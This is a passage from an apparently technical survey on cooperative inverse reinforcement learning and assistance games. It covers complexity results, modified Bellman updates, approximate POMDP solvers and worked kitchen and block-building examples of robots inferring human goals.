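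In this version the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4). The growth slows to roughly T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy to the assistant through a sequence of actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on T^(1/2). Halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate and four times as many at the T^(1/2) rate.

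The number of rounds needed can be large even for small games. If each player has five actions, the bound multiplies T^(3/4) by 25. Ignoring logarithms and taking the unspecified constant as 1, the bound exceeds the highest possible total reward until about 390,000 rounds have passed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the factors for the number of actions may be larger than necessary, so actual learning could be much faster.

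The guarantee also requires the human to follow her half of the algorithm, which few people would do unaided. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, whereas the robot in the 2016 definition learns only from states and actions. Finally, the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and two human actions, the players lose at least T/6 compared with the best fixed pair.

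### Why 63% is the limit

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e, using a reduction from maximum coverage. In that problem, the task is to pick k sets from a collection of overlapping sets so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the best coverage is NP-hard.

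In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a preference, each set is a possible response by the assistant, and the human has k actions that serve only as signals. A response earns 1 if its set contains the human's preference, and 0 otherwise. Since the assistant can give only one response to each signal, it can use at most k different responses. Choosing the best k responses is the same task as choosing the best k sets.

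The corresponding result for learning over repeated rounds holds unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time by a randomized algorithm that may wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes". Most theorists expect RP and NP to differ.

This reduction gives a lower bound on difficulty, which the argument from POMDPs does not, and it applies to CIRL as well. The coverage game is a two-step CIRL game in which the human signals at the first step and only the robot's action at the second affects the reward. Finding an optimal policy pair for a CIRL game is therefore NP-hard, even with two steps and no randomness in the environment. Over a finite horizon, the problem is still within PSPACE, but these results leave open where it lies between NP and PSPACE.

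The coverage game is hard when the number of signals grows along with the rest of the game but remains too small to give each preference its own signal. If every preference had its own signal, the human could tell the assistant exactly what she wanted. The assistant could also try all M_A³ of its policies in polynomial time if there were only three signals, however many preferences there were.

The main case the positive result doesn't cover is long interaction under one fixed preference. Each round in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game ends after a single response, and θ may be different in the next. The assistant learns which response suits each human action. Unlike the robot in the kitchen, it doesn't gather evidence over many steps about what one person wants. The paper leaves this case to future work, along with games in which the assistant also has private information.

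### From worst cases to particular games

A hardness result describes the worst case across a family of games, so it doesn't show that any particular game is difficult. Because CIRL is NP-hard, every polynomial-time solver will fail to find the best policy pair in some games, unless P = NP. A developer can still build a solver that works well on the games that matter, or accept policies that are good but not optimal. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant operates in a game far too large for exact planning.

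Restricting the size of the policy makes the general problem somewhat easier, but it is still hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description, for a POMDP that runs for a finite number of steps, is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is hard, which may explain why researchers often estimate a policy's value from simulated runs.

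How a game is described also affects how efficient an algorithm looks. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) stresses that compact descriptions dramatically affect worst-case complexity. If 20 yes-or-no features describe what a person wants in a meal, θ has 2²⁰ possible values, or about a million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm takes polynomial time in the number of possible preferences, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features.

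Some games are easy to solve because one action by the human reveals their goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac simplify planning by assuming that the robot will know the human's goal with certainty after the current step. From then on, the two players can act as a single agent in an ordinary MDP. This assumption is usually too optimistic, because one action rarely reveals the goal completely. But they prove that it is exact under fairly mild conditions, in which both players can independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions.

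## Bellman updates that compute the human's reply

A Bellman update calculates the value of a decision from the values of the situations that may follow it. In the single-agent problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived from a CIRL game, every update has to search over all the decision rules the human might follow. Two later papers replaced this search with a calculation of what the human would do. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) derived the human's behavior from a psychological model of teaching. Malik and colleagues then found a simpler calculation that works in ordinary POMDP solvers.

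### Value iteration in an ordinary POMDP

Value iteration starts at the last step and works backwards. It builds conditional plans, written σ = (a, v), where a is an action and v assigns a shorter plan to each observation that may follow. For each plan it calculates an α-vector, the list of what the plan earns on average from each hidden state:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′, z | s, a) · α_v(z)(s′)

The sum runs over every next state s′ and observation z. Each term is the value of following the plan v(z) from s′, multiplied by the probability of that s′ and z.

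The agent doesn't know the hidden state, so it averages the entries of the α-vector, using its belief as the weights. A plan that earns 1 if the human wants soup and 0 if she wants a sandwich is worth 0.3 to a robot that gives soup a probability of 0.3. On a graph with the probability of soup along the bottom, each plan's value is a straight line, and the best attainable value at any belief is the height of the top line there. Sondik showed in 1971 that, for a finite number of steps, finitely many α-vectors are enough to compute the best value at every belief, even though there are infinitely many beliefs.

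Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe how a planner moves back one step. It combines every action with every way of assigning the existing plans to the observations, and calculates an α-vector for each combination. It then prunes the plans that aren't the best at any belief. Some are easy to find because a single other plan earns at least as much in every state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) points out that a planner can discard these at any iteration, since they never raise the maximum value at any belief. Other plans are worse than different plans at different beliefs, and the planner has to solve a linear program for each plan to find them. Once the planner reaches the first step, it picks the plan with the highest value at the initial belief.

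### A teacher and a learner who anticipate each other

Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution for people who make mistakes and haven't agreed on a strategy with the robot beforehand. They started from research on how people teach, in which a teacher picks examples that will lead a learner to the right conclusion, and the learner interprets the examples knowing why the teacher picked them. They changed the teacher's aim from informing the learner to getting the meal cooked, so the human teaches the robot only as far as that helps.

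Their human is Boltzmann-rational, and she sees the robot's action before choosing her own. They justify this order by pointing out that people can usually predict a robot's action from the start of its movement. If Q is the total reward the pair can expect from a given pair of actions, she chooses with probability

π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

The robot's current belief b is one of the inputs. She is pedagogic, because Q includes the effect of her action on what the robot will believe and do next. The robot is pragmatic, because it uses this same formula to interpret her:

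b′(θ) ∝ π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q, averaged over its belief and over her likely replies. A Bellman equation completes the system:

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[Q′(s′, b′, a′ᴴ, a′ᴿ; θ)]

The three equations are circular, because the new belief b′ depends on the human's policy, which depends on Q, which depends on b′. Each backup therefore has to find a fixed point, where the human's policy and the robot's interpretation of her actions are consistent with each other. The planner can still work backwards through the game one step at a time, because the next step's values Q′ are already known.

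There may be more than one fixed point, as Fisac and colleagues warn. In their example, the human presses a red or a blue button and the robot picks up a red or a blue object. As with the codes in the slot-machine example, she can match the colors or reverse them, as long as the robot interprets her presses by the same code. Suppose the right object is worth 1, both colors are equally likely, and β = 2. Under either code, she then presses the correct button with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

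The same equations also permit a much worse outcome. If the robot ignores the buttons and always picks up the blue object, neither button helps the human, so she presses one at random. Her choice then carries no information, so always picking blue is as good a guess as any, and the pair succeeds half the time. A fixed point guarantees only that the two policies are consistent with each other, so a planner that stops at the first fixed point it finds may return this one.

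### Reading the human's reply from the α-vectors

Malik and colleagues avoid the fixed point by planning in terms of what the robot will do instead of what it will believe. A conditional plan σ = (aᴿ, v) already says how the robot will respond to each of the human's actions. The human, unlike the robot, knows the whole state s = (x, θ), where x is the world state. She therefore doesn't have to average over a belief, because one entry of an α-vector tells her exactly what to expect. If she takes action aᴴ, the robot continues with the plan v(aᴴ), so the action is worth

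Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

The sum runs over the next states s′. A planner works backwards from the end, so it has already calculated every α-vector in this formula when it evaluates σ.

Because this human adapts to the robot's plan, the probabilities of her actions differ from one plan to the next, and nobody can write them down before planning starts. Malik and colleagues calculate them during the backup. For a perfectly rational human, the probability of reaching s′ and observing aᴴ is

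P(s′, aᴴ | s, σ) = T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · 1[aᴴ = argmax Q_H(s, ·, σ)]

where the last factor is 1 for her best action and 0 for the others. Putting these probabilities into the ordinary formula for α-vectors gives the modified Bellman update:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

where the maximum is over the human's actions. Malik and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state. If it also depended on the players' actions, as it does in the 2016 definition, it would have to be part of Q_H.

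Their Theorem 1 states that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game. This works because the human can choose her action separately for each value of θ. A plan's value at a belief is a weighted sum with one group of terms for each θ, and her action if she wanted soup doesn't affect the terms for a sandwich. The best decision rule therefore takes the best action for each recipe, whatever the weights are. With three actions and six recipes, the standard backup tries 3⁶ = 729 rules for each robot plan, while the modified one compares 3 × 6 = 18 numbers for each world state. Pruning is also safe, because if the planner replaces a later plan with one that is better at the belief the robot will hold by then, the human can keep her decision rule and the pair earns at least as much.

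The planner now chooses only among the |Aᴿ| robot actions. By Theorem 2, this reduces the time and memory needed for each step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, the number of decision rules.

The maximum assumes a human who never errs. Malik and colleagues relax this by letting her choose each action with a probability that depends on her action values:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(aᴴ | Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ)) · Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

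The outer sum runs over her actions and the inner one over the next states. Boltzmann rationality is one choice for π_H. Another is a policy that takes the best action most of the time and a random action otherwise.

### One backup by hand

A kitchen with two ingredients and two steps is small enough to calculate by hand, but with the two-ingredient recipes used earlier, the robot never has to learn which dish the human wants. It can add bread and then do nothing, and she can add whatever else either dish needs. Suppose instead that a sandwich takes three units of bread, while soup takes one unit of bread and three of tomatoes. Any surplus spoils the dish. The pair earns 1 if the right dish is ready after two steps, both dishes are equally likely, and γ = 1.

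With one step left, a robot plan is a single action. Suppose the robot added bread at the first step. The human has added bread too, added tomatoes, or done nothing. For each case, the table gives the α-vector entries of the three one-step plans, and the human's action where success is possible.

| Prepared so far, and dish wanted | Robot adds bread | Robot adds tomatoes | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
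| 2 bread, sandwich | 1 (she does nothing) | 0 | 1 (she adds bread) |
| 2 bread, soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 bread and 1 tomatoes, sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 bread and 1 tomatoes, soup | 0 | 1 (she adds tomatoes) | 0 |
| 1 bread, sandwich | 1 (she adds bread) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 bread, soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot follows a two-step plan: it adds bread, and then adds tomatoes if the human added tomatoes, and bread otherwise. The human's action values come from the table. If she wants a sandwich, adding bread is worth 1, because it leads to two units of bread and the robot will add a third. Doing nothing is also worth 1, because it leads to one unit of bread, the robot will add another, and she can add the third herself. Adding tomatoes is worth 0. If she wants soup, adding tomatoes is worth 1 and her other actions are worth 0.

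The maximum is 1 for either dish. At the start of the game, this plan's α-vector is 1 for both the sandwich and soup, so the plan is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1 at the robot's initial belief. The planner computed six action values to get this result, without listing any of the nine decision rules. If the robot instead adds bread twice, whatever the human does, the plan's α-vector has entries of 1 and 0, and the plan is worth only 1/2. No plan that ignores the human's first action is worth more than that.

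The version for imperfect humans replaces the maxima with averages. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, each 1 in the table falls to about 0.987, because she picks the one right action out of three with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 2). Backing up once more gives about 0.983 for the sandwich and 0.973 for soup, so the plan is worth 0.978. With β = 1, it is worth only 0.36.

The robot can also now recover from her mistakes. A human with β = 5 who wants soup adds bread at the first step with probability 0.007, and one who wants a sandwich does so with probability 0.498. After seeing bread, the robot gives soup a probability of about 1.4% instead of 0, so her later actions can still correct its belief.

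### How the two updates differ

The update of Fisac and colleagues is specific to Boltzmann-rational humans, but that of Malik and colleagues works with any human policy that is a function of the human's action values. Their calculation would work for any human whose action probabilities are known, but they add this condition because a human who ignored her action values would also ignore the robot's plan, and the two would no longer interact.

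The methods also store different things. Fisac and colleagues solved their two-recipe example by storing values on a grid of beliefs, because beliefs can vary continuously. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two recipes and 3,003 for six, and the values between the points are only estimates. Malik and colleagues use α-vectors, each of which gives the value of its plan at every belief, so they write that the earlier algorithm lacks their guarantee of optimality. Fisac and colleagues had already switched to a modified form of POMDP value iteration for games with four recipes.

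Searching over plans also removes the bad outcome with the two buttons. "Always pick up the blue object" is a plan with entries 1 and 0, so it is worth 1/2. "Pick up the object that matches the button" has entries 1 and 1, so it is worth 1. Value iteration compares the two and keeps the better one. But the plan that reverses the colors is also worth 1, so the choice between these two codes remains arbitrary.

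Theorem 1 covers only the version with the maximum, and its guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to imperfect humans. Improving the robot's response to some human action can never make a plan worse with a maximum, but it can with a Boltzmann-rational human. Suppose β = 5 and the human's right action leads to a value of 1. If the robot repairs some of the damage after her wrong action, that action leads to a value of 0.3, she chooses it about 3% of the time, and the plan is worth 0.979. If the robot repairs nothing, the wrong action leads to a value of 0, she chooses it less than 1% of the time, and the plan is worth 0.993.

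The plan with the worse response scores higher because the risk of a ruined meal makes her more careful. But the helpful response is better in every state, so pruning may remove the unhelpful one, and with it the highest-scoring plan. If the planner keeps the unhelpful response, the robot has to follow through and let the meal spoil after a slip, even though helping would be better by then. Fisac and colleagues' robot doesn't have this problem, because it chooses the best action for its current belief at every step.

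In games without a last step, value iteration may not converge to a single answer if the human is Boltzmann-rational, because both updates then average action values with Boltzmann weights. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) studied this kind of averaging and constructed an MDP with two states and two actions in which, for a range of β, value iteration has two fixed points, so the answer can depend on the starting values. Ordinary value iteration always converges to the same answer because taking a maximum never increases the largest difference between two sets of values, whereas Boltzmann averaging can increase it. Games with a fixed number of steps avoid this problem because the planner calculates each step once from the step after it.

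### Running times

Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration with the standard and the modified backup in the two-ingredient kitchen:

| Recipes | Standard backup | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 394.546 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.307 s |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the modified backup was about 63 times as fast with two recipes and 3,500 times as fast with three. These ratios are far larger than the factors of 9 and 27 that Theorem 2 gives for a single step, because the savings multiply from step to step.

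If the games last two steps, going from two recipes to three multiplies the standard method's unpruned plans by 81, close to the measured 89-fold increase in time. With four recipes, storing one eight-byte number for each of the roughly 3.5 billion plans would take 28 GB. The modified method has 81 two-step plans however many recipes there are. Extra recipes only lengthen its α-vectors, and its running time rose about fourfold as the number of recipes tripled.

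Adding ingredients slowed both methods much more. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

### What stays exponential

The time for a third ingredient rises so steeply because the human's actions are the robot's observations. A plan needs a branch for each of them, and with |Γ| plans available for the next step there are |Γ| ways to fill each branch. Pineau and colleagues give the worst case for one backup as

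|Γₜ| = |A| · |Γₜ₋₁|^|Z|

where |A| is the number of actions, |Z| the number of observations, and |Γₜ₋₁| the number of plans from the previous backup. For the modified update, |A| is the number of robot actions and |Z| the number of human actions. Without pruning, the number of plans grows as follows:

| Steps left | Two ingredients (3 actions each) | Three ingredients (4 actions each) |
|---|---|---|
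| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 × 3³ = 81 | 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 |
| 3 | 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323 | 4 × 1,024⁴ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹² |

A fourth step would bring the two-ingredient kitchen to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ plans. In a game with random events, a plan would also need a branch for each world state that might come next. The number of plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, although Pineau and colleagues report that with good pruning, the growth is often only exponential in practice.

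The formula also resolves an apparent contradiction in Malik and colleagues' paper. In the main text they call POMDP algorithms exponential in the number of actions, but in the proof of Theorem 2 they treat the computation for one step as linear in that number. The computation is linear for a single backup from a given set of plans, since |A| appears only once as a factor. But the size of that set also depends on |A|, because each earlier backup introduced a factor of |A|. With three observations, three steps produce |A|¹³ plans, since the exponent is 1 + 3 + 9.

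For a fixed number of steps and observations, the number of plans is therefore polynomial in |A|, although the exponent can be enormous. In the standard method, |A| grows exponentially with the number of recipes, so the number of plans does too. With two recipes, the standard method has 27 joint actions, while the modified method has 3 robot actions. At three steps, that gives 27¹³ plans (about 4 × 10¹⁸) for the standard method and 3¹³ (1,594,323) for the modified one.

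The modified update removes the exponential dependence on the number of recipes but not the dependence on the length of the game. Longer games need approximate solvers, which evaluate plans only at selected beliefs or sample possible futures. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the exponential improvement but still consider this kind of planning intractable for a robot that must work out its strategy during the task.

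### A human who knows the robot's plan

The human's action values depend on the robot's plan σ, so to choose as the update predicts, she must know what the robot will do after each of her possible actions, including those she never takes. Boltzmann rationality doesn't weaken this assumption much, because it adds noise to her choice but still assumes she knows the plan perfectly. Fisac and colleagues similarly assume that she knows the robot's belief. They admit that a person can't observe it, but suppose that she infers it from the robot's behavior, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her actions.

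In the kitchen problem worked by hand, seven of the 81 two-step plans have a value of 1 for both dishes. In one of the seven, the robot first adds bread, then adds bread again if the human did nothing and tomatoes otherwise. A human who wants a sandwich must know this and wait for one step, because if she starts with bread, the robot ruins the sandwich with tomatoes. Value iteration gives this plan the same value as the one from the example, in which the robot responds to bread with bread. Even under that plan, she has to know that the robot will add the third unit, because if she adds one too, there will be four.

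This is the perfect prior coordination that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed for optimal policy pairs. The faster backup finds such a pair sooner but provides no way to get a real person to follow it. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people resolve such ambiguities by choosing the same "focal points", solutions that stand out as natural, such as pressing the blue button for the blue object.

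Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn this idea into a procedure. They start with a human who acts as if she were alone and a robot that interprets her actions on that basis. They then calculate how a human would act if she anticipated this robot, and how a second robot should interpret that human. The focal point is therefore behavior that makes sense without a partner.

In the paper's example, the players build one of two shapes from blocks and have already stacked two. The "side" shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the "mixed" shape needs one at the side and one on top. A human acting alone would place a block at the side for the side shape, and would be equally likely to choose either position for the mixed shape. If the robot's initial probability for the side shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it only to 2b/(1 + b), however rational the human is. At b = 1/4 this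 is 0.4, so the robot still considers the mixed shape more likely and puts its block on top, which is wrong if the human wanted the side shape.

A human who anticipates this robot has a reason to be clearer. If she wants the mixed shape, she puts her block on top, because only that shape needs a block there and the robot is then more likely to respond correctly. A block at the side now means that she wants the side shape, and a robot that follows the same reasoning becomes certain of this.

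Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signals and signaling doesn't reduce the reward. Once the planner has solved the version of the game in which the robot knows the goal, the remaining computation grows only in proportion to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. If one action is the best signal for several goals, it only partly reveals which goal the human has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the multi-step version of the procedure to future work.

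## Approximate solvers for CIRL games

Even with the modified Bellman update, an exact solver has to handle about 4.4 trillion plans before pruning in a kitchen task with three ingredients and three steps. Malik and colleagues therefore also built the update into two approximate POMDP solvers. One computes values only at selected beliefs, and the other estimates them from simulated games. Other researchers simplified the problem by fixing how the robot learns or by limiting how far the players reason about each other.

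### Backups at selected beliefs

An exact solver keeps every plan that is best at some belief, including beliefs the agent will never hold. Pineau and colleagues' point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps at most one plan for each belief in a chosen set B. At each of these beliefs, it finds the best continuation for every action and possible observation, adds up the results for each action, and keeps the plan that starts with the best action. With 50 beliefs, it carries at most 50 plans, each stored as an α-vector, from one step to the next, and each backup takes polynomial time.

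PBVI alternates between running backups and adding beliefs to B. It finds new beliefs by simulating one step forward from those already in B, so it concentrates on beliefs the agent can reach. A user can stop it after any round. If the starting values are low enough, the result is a lower bound on the true value, because leaving out a plan can only reduce the estimate.

Pineau and colleagues prove that the error is at most

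(R_max − R_min) · δ_B / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. The density δ_B is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest belief in B, measured by adding up the differences in probability.

This bound is loose. At γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 400, so if the total reward in a game is at most 1, the bound is uninformative until δ_B falls below 0.0025. With two recipes, covering all beliefs that densely takes about 400 evenly spaced points, and the number grows exponentially with the number of recipes. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) points out that practical solvers don't sample the reachable beliefs uniformly, so δ_B can stay large even as B grows.

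CIRL games are much easier to cover when the human is perfectly rational, because the robot can then reach only finitely many beliefs. With two equally likely recipes, the robot's probability for soup can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. If B contains these three beliefs for every combination of prepared ingredients, δ_B is zero. This advantage disappears when the human is Boltzmann-rational.

To adapt PBVI to CIRL, Malik and colleagues replace the observation probabilities in the backup with the probabilities of the human's actions, calculated from her action values. They state the same error bound for the adapted solver, but their printed formula wrongly chooses the robot's continuation after each human action separately. This works in an ordinary POMDP because the probability of an observation doesn't depend on what the agent does next. In CIRL, the probability of a human action does depend on what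 the robot does next, since the human decides whether to add bread by comparing how the robot would respond to each of her actions. The formula instead calculates the probability of each action as though the robot would continue the same way whatever she did.

The two-step kitchen from the previous section shows the problem. Suppose the human certainly wants a sandwich, which takes three units of bread, and the robot adds one at the first step:

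- If she adds bread too, the robot's best continuation under the formula is to do nothing. With a robot that always did nothing next, she would certainly add bread, so this case contributes 1.
- If she does nothing, the robot's best continuation is to add bread. With a robot that always added bread next, she could equally well add bread or wait. If she splits such ties evenly, this case contributes 1/2.

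The total is 1.5, although the game never yields more than 1. The error bound does hold for a rational human if each backup finds the best combination of continuations, because the backup is then equivalent to one in the coordinator's POMDP. But finding that combination is NP-hard in general, since the coverage game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues is a special case. A solver for a small kitchen can try every combination.

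Malik and colleagues ran the standard and adapted versions of PBVI for one hour each on the cooking game. Both reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three and four ingredients. With five ingredients, the standard version got a value of 0, meaning it found no plan that ever completed the right dish. The adapted version still reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients.

Adding recipes made the problem harder for both versions. With four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.67875 and the standard version 0.45125. The maximum is 0.9025, the value of a reward of 1 after two steps at γ = 0.95 (0.95²). The standard version reached exactly half the maximum, which is consistent with a plan that worked for two of the four recipes. The adapted version reached close to three quarters, so it was probably still failing on one recipe after an hour.

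### Sampling possible futures

Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, plans only from the agent's current situation. It simulates the game many times, picks one action, and plans again after the next observation. Each simulation draws a hidden state from the current belief and then follows a tree of possible histories. After history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

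V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha))

Here V(ha) is the average reward in earlier simulations that took action a after h, and N counts visits. The second term favors actions the solver has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. When a simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, the solver adds it, finishes the game with random actions, and updates the averages along the path.

POMCP works well with large state spaces because it samples states instead of listing them, but it works poorly when there are many actions. The coordinator's version of a kitchen with four recipes and four ingredients has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 joint actions. With 30,000 simulations, the solver tries each one fewer than ten times on average, even at the first step.

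Malik and colleagues avoid the decision rules by keeping a running average, at each node and for every θ, of the reward that followed each of the human's actions. A simulation that drew soup uses the soup averages to choose her action, with the same bonus for rarely tried actions, and then updates only those averages. The tree now branches over five robot actions and five human actions, but only about a quarter of the simulations update each recipe's averages.

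Malik and colleagues state that, with suitable exploration, the adapted solver's value estimates converge to the optimal values, and that their bias shrinks in proportion to log N / N as the number of visits N grows. They argue that the human's value estimates converge to their true values, after which she is just part of an ordinary POMDP. But those true values depend on the robot's later choices, which the solver is still learning from her simulated behavior. The argument doesn't rule out that the two sets of estimates settle on policies that fit each other but earn less reward than the best pair.

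In the experiments, the adapted solver did better than standard POMCP and FV-POMCP, a tree-search method for teams whose members can see each other's actions. With two recipes and 30,000 simulations, standard POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, and only the adapted solver could handle six or seven. With four recipes and four ingredients, the average values were:

| Solver | Value after 30,000 simulations |
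|---|---|
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Standard POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |

The spreads are large compared with the differences. If they are standard deviations and the results are roughly bell-shaped, about three in ten runs of the adapted solver fell below FV-POMCP's average.

One of the cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states, far too many for exact planning. For a method that never lists the states, the difficulty depends more on the number of actions and the length of the game than on the number of states.

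The second test extends RockSample, a standard POMDP problem in which a rover collects rocks on Mars. Only the human knows what each type of rock is worth. She steers the rover during working hours, and it moves by itself for the rest of the day. Each action is a whole path, so the number of actions rises quickly with the length of a turn. With ten possible sets of rock values and only four one-step moves, the human would already have 4¹⁰, or about a million, decision rules.

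On a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of their 16 GB of memory almost immediately whenever the rover could move more than one step by itself. Within two hours, the adapted solver found what Malik and colleagues describe as the optimal policy for turns of two steps each.

*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of estimates for each θ with a physical robot. A person and the robot collected items from a shopping list that only the person knew, and each was unable to pick up certain items. The solver also tracked what the robot believed about the person's abilities and what the person believed about the robot's. Lee and colleagues assumed that the person followed a fixed policy, so that the two would not reason endlessly about each other's reasoning.

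The analysis included 24 of the 28 participants recruited. Teams with the new solver earned significantly more over the last three of five rounds than teams with standard POMCP (p = 0.002). The experiment shows that the method can run in a real task with six moves per player. It doesn't isolate the benefit of the separate estimates, because the standard solver lacked both those estimates and a model of either player's abilities.

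In long games, random play at the end of each simulation rarely completes anything useful, so it guides the search poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant guides its search with a neural network instead.

### Choosing a demonstration for a robot that runs IRL

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a narrower problem, in which the human must choose a demonstration for a robot that learns from it by IRL and then acts alone. They approximated the solution because an exact one would have to track the robot's belief throughout.

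They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = φ(s)ᵀθ. The features φ(s) might measure how close a robot is to several landmarks, and θ gives the weight of each. Two policies with the same expected feature totals then earn the same reward. A robot that takes the demonstration for expert behavior will therefore try to match its feature totals. The human chooses the trajectory τ that maximizes

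φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she earns during the demonstration. In the second term, φ(τ) contains the feature totals of the demonstration, and φ_θ contains the average totals the robot would expect if θ were the true reward. The squared distance between them penalizes a misleading demonstration, and η sets the size of the penalty. When η = 0, she demonstrates the most rewarding behavior.

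Suppose a step near landmark A is worth 1 and a step near landmark B is worth 0.9. The robot expects a slightly imperfect expert to average 5.5 steps near A and 4.5 near B. Spending all ten steps near A earns 10, but its squared distance from those averages is 40.5. Spending five steps near A, one walking and four near B earns 8.6, and its squared distance is 0.5. The mixed demonstration scores higher once η exceeds 0.035, because it shows the robot that both places are valuable.

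The rule is not guaranteed to find the best demonstration. The important quantity is regret, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred θ rather than the true one. Regret takes a lot of computation, so they use the distance between feature totals instead.

They tested the rule with simulated humans on a grid, using 500 randomly drawn reward parameters and either three or ten features. The rule led to lower regret and more accurate reward estimates than expert demonstrations did. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that make the same path best.

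A real teacher would have to know which features the robot uses and how it learns from them. Osa and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give a nearly optimal demonstration than to teach optimally, since teaching also requires them to consider how the robot learns. Another limitation of this scheme is that the robot interprets the demonstration as expert behavior even when the human has chosen it to teach.

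### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the robot take the teaching into account, but only for one round. Their method, pragmatic-pedagogic best response (PPBR), is exact for a class of games they call action-separable. A game belongs to this class, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions when both players are perfectly rational:

- Every goal has at least one best action for a human who anticipates a robot running IRL, and no goal shares a best action with another.
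- If she takes any of these actions and the robot then responds correctly, the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The first condition lets one human action identify the goal, and the second ensures that the human loses no reward by taking that action. Because the human moves first, the robot can use the information immediately. Together they get as much reward as if both had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better, so the solution is optimal.

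The algorithm tests the conditions and finds the signals as follows:

1. Compute the value of every pair of actions for each goal, assuming both players know the goal.
2. For each human action, compute what a "literal" robot would believe if it assumed that she was acting alone.
3. Compute the literal robot's response to that belief, with some Boltzmann noise.
4. For each goal, find the human actions that earn the most on average given those responses.
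5. Stop if two goals share an action, or if any chosen action loses reward compared with step 1.
6. Otherwise, return the match between goals and actions. The robot looks up the human's action and pursues the corresponding goal.

In the block-building example, where the players still have to complete either the side shape or the mixed one, each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1. With an initial probability of 1/4 for the side shape and a noise setting of β = 1 for the literal robot, steps 2 to 4 give:

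| Human's block | Literal robot places its block | Value for the side shape | Value for the mixed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | At the side 40% of the time, on top 60% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | At the side 88% of the time, on top 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the side shape should place her block at the side, and one who wants the mixed shape should place hers on top. With the right response, either action leads to the full reward of 2, so the game passes both tests.

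The noise in step 3 is essential. Without it, the literal robot would put its block on top after a block at the side, and at the side after a block on top. Both sequences complete the mixed shape, so a human who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer either. For the same reason, a human who wanted the side shape couldn't stop this robot from building the mixed one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the initial probability of the side shape is below 1/3. The PPBR robot builds the right shape from any initial belief that doesn't exclude it, if the human is perfectly rational.

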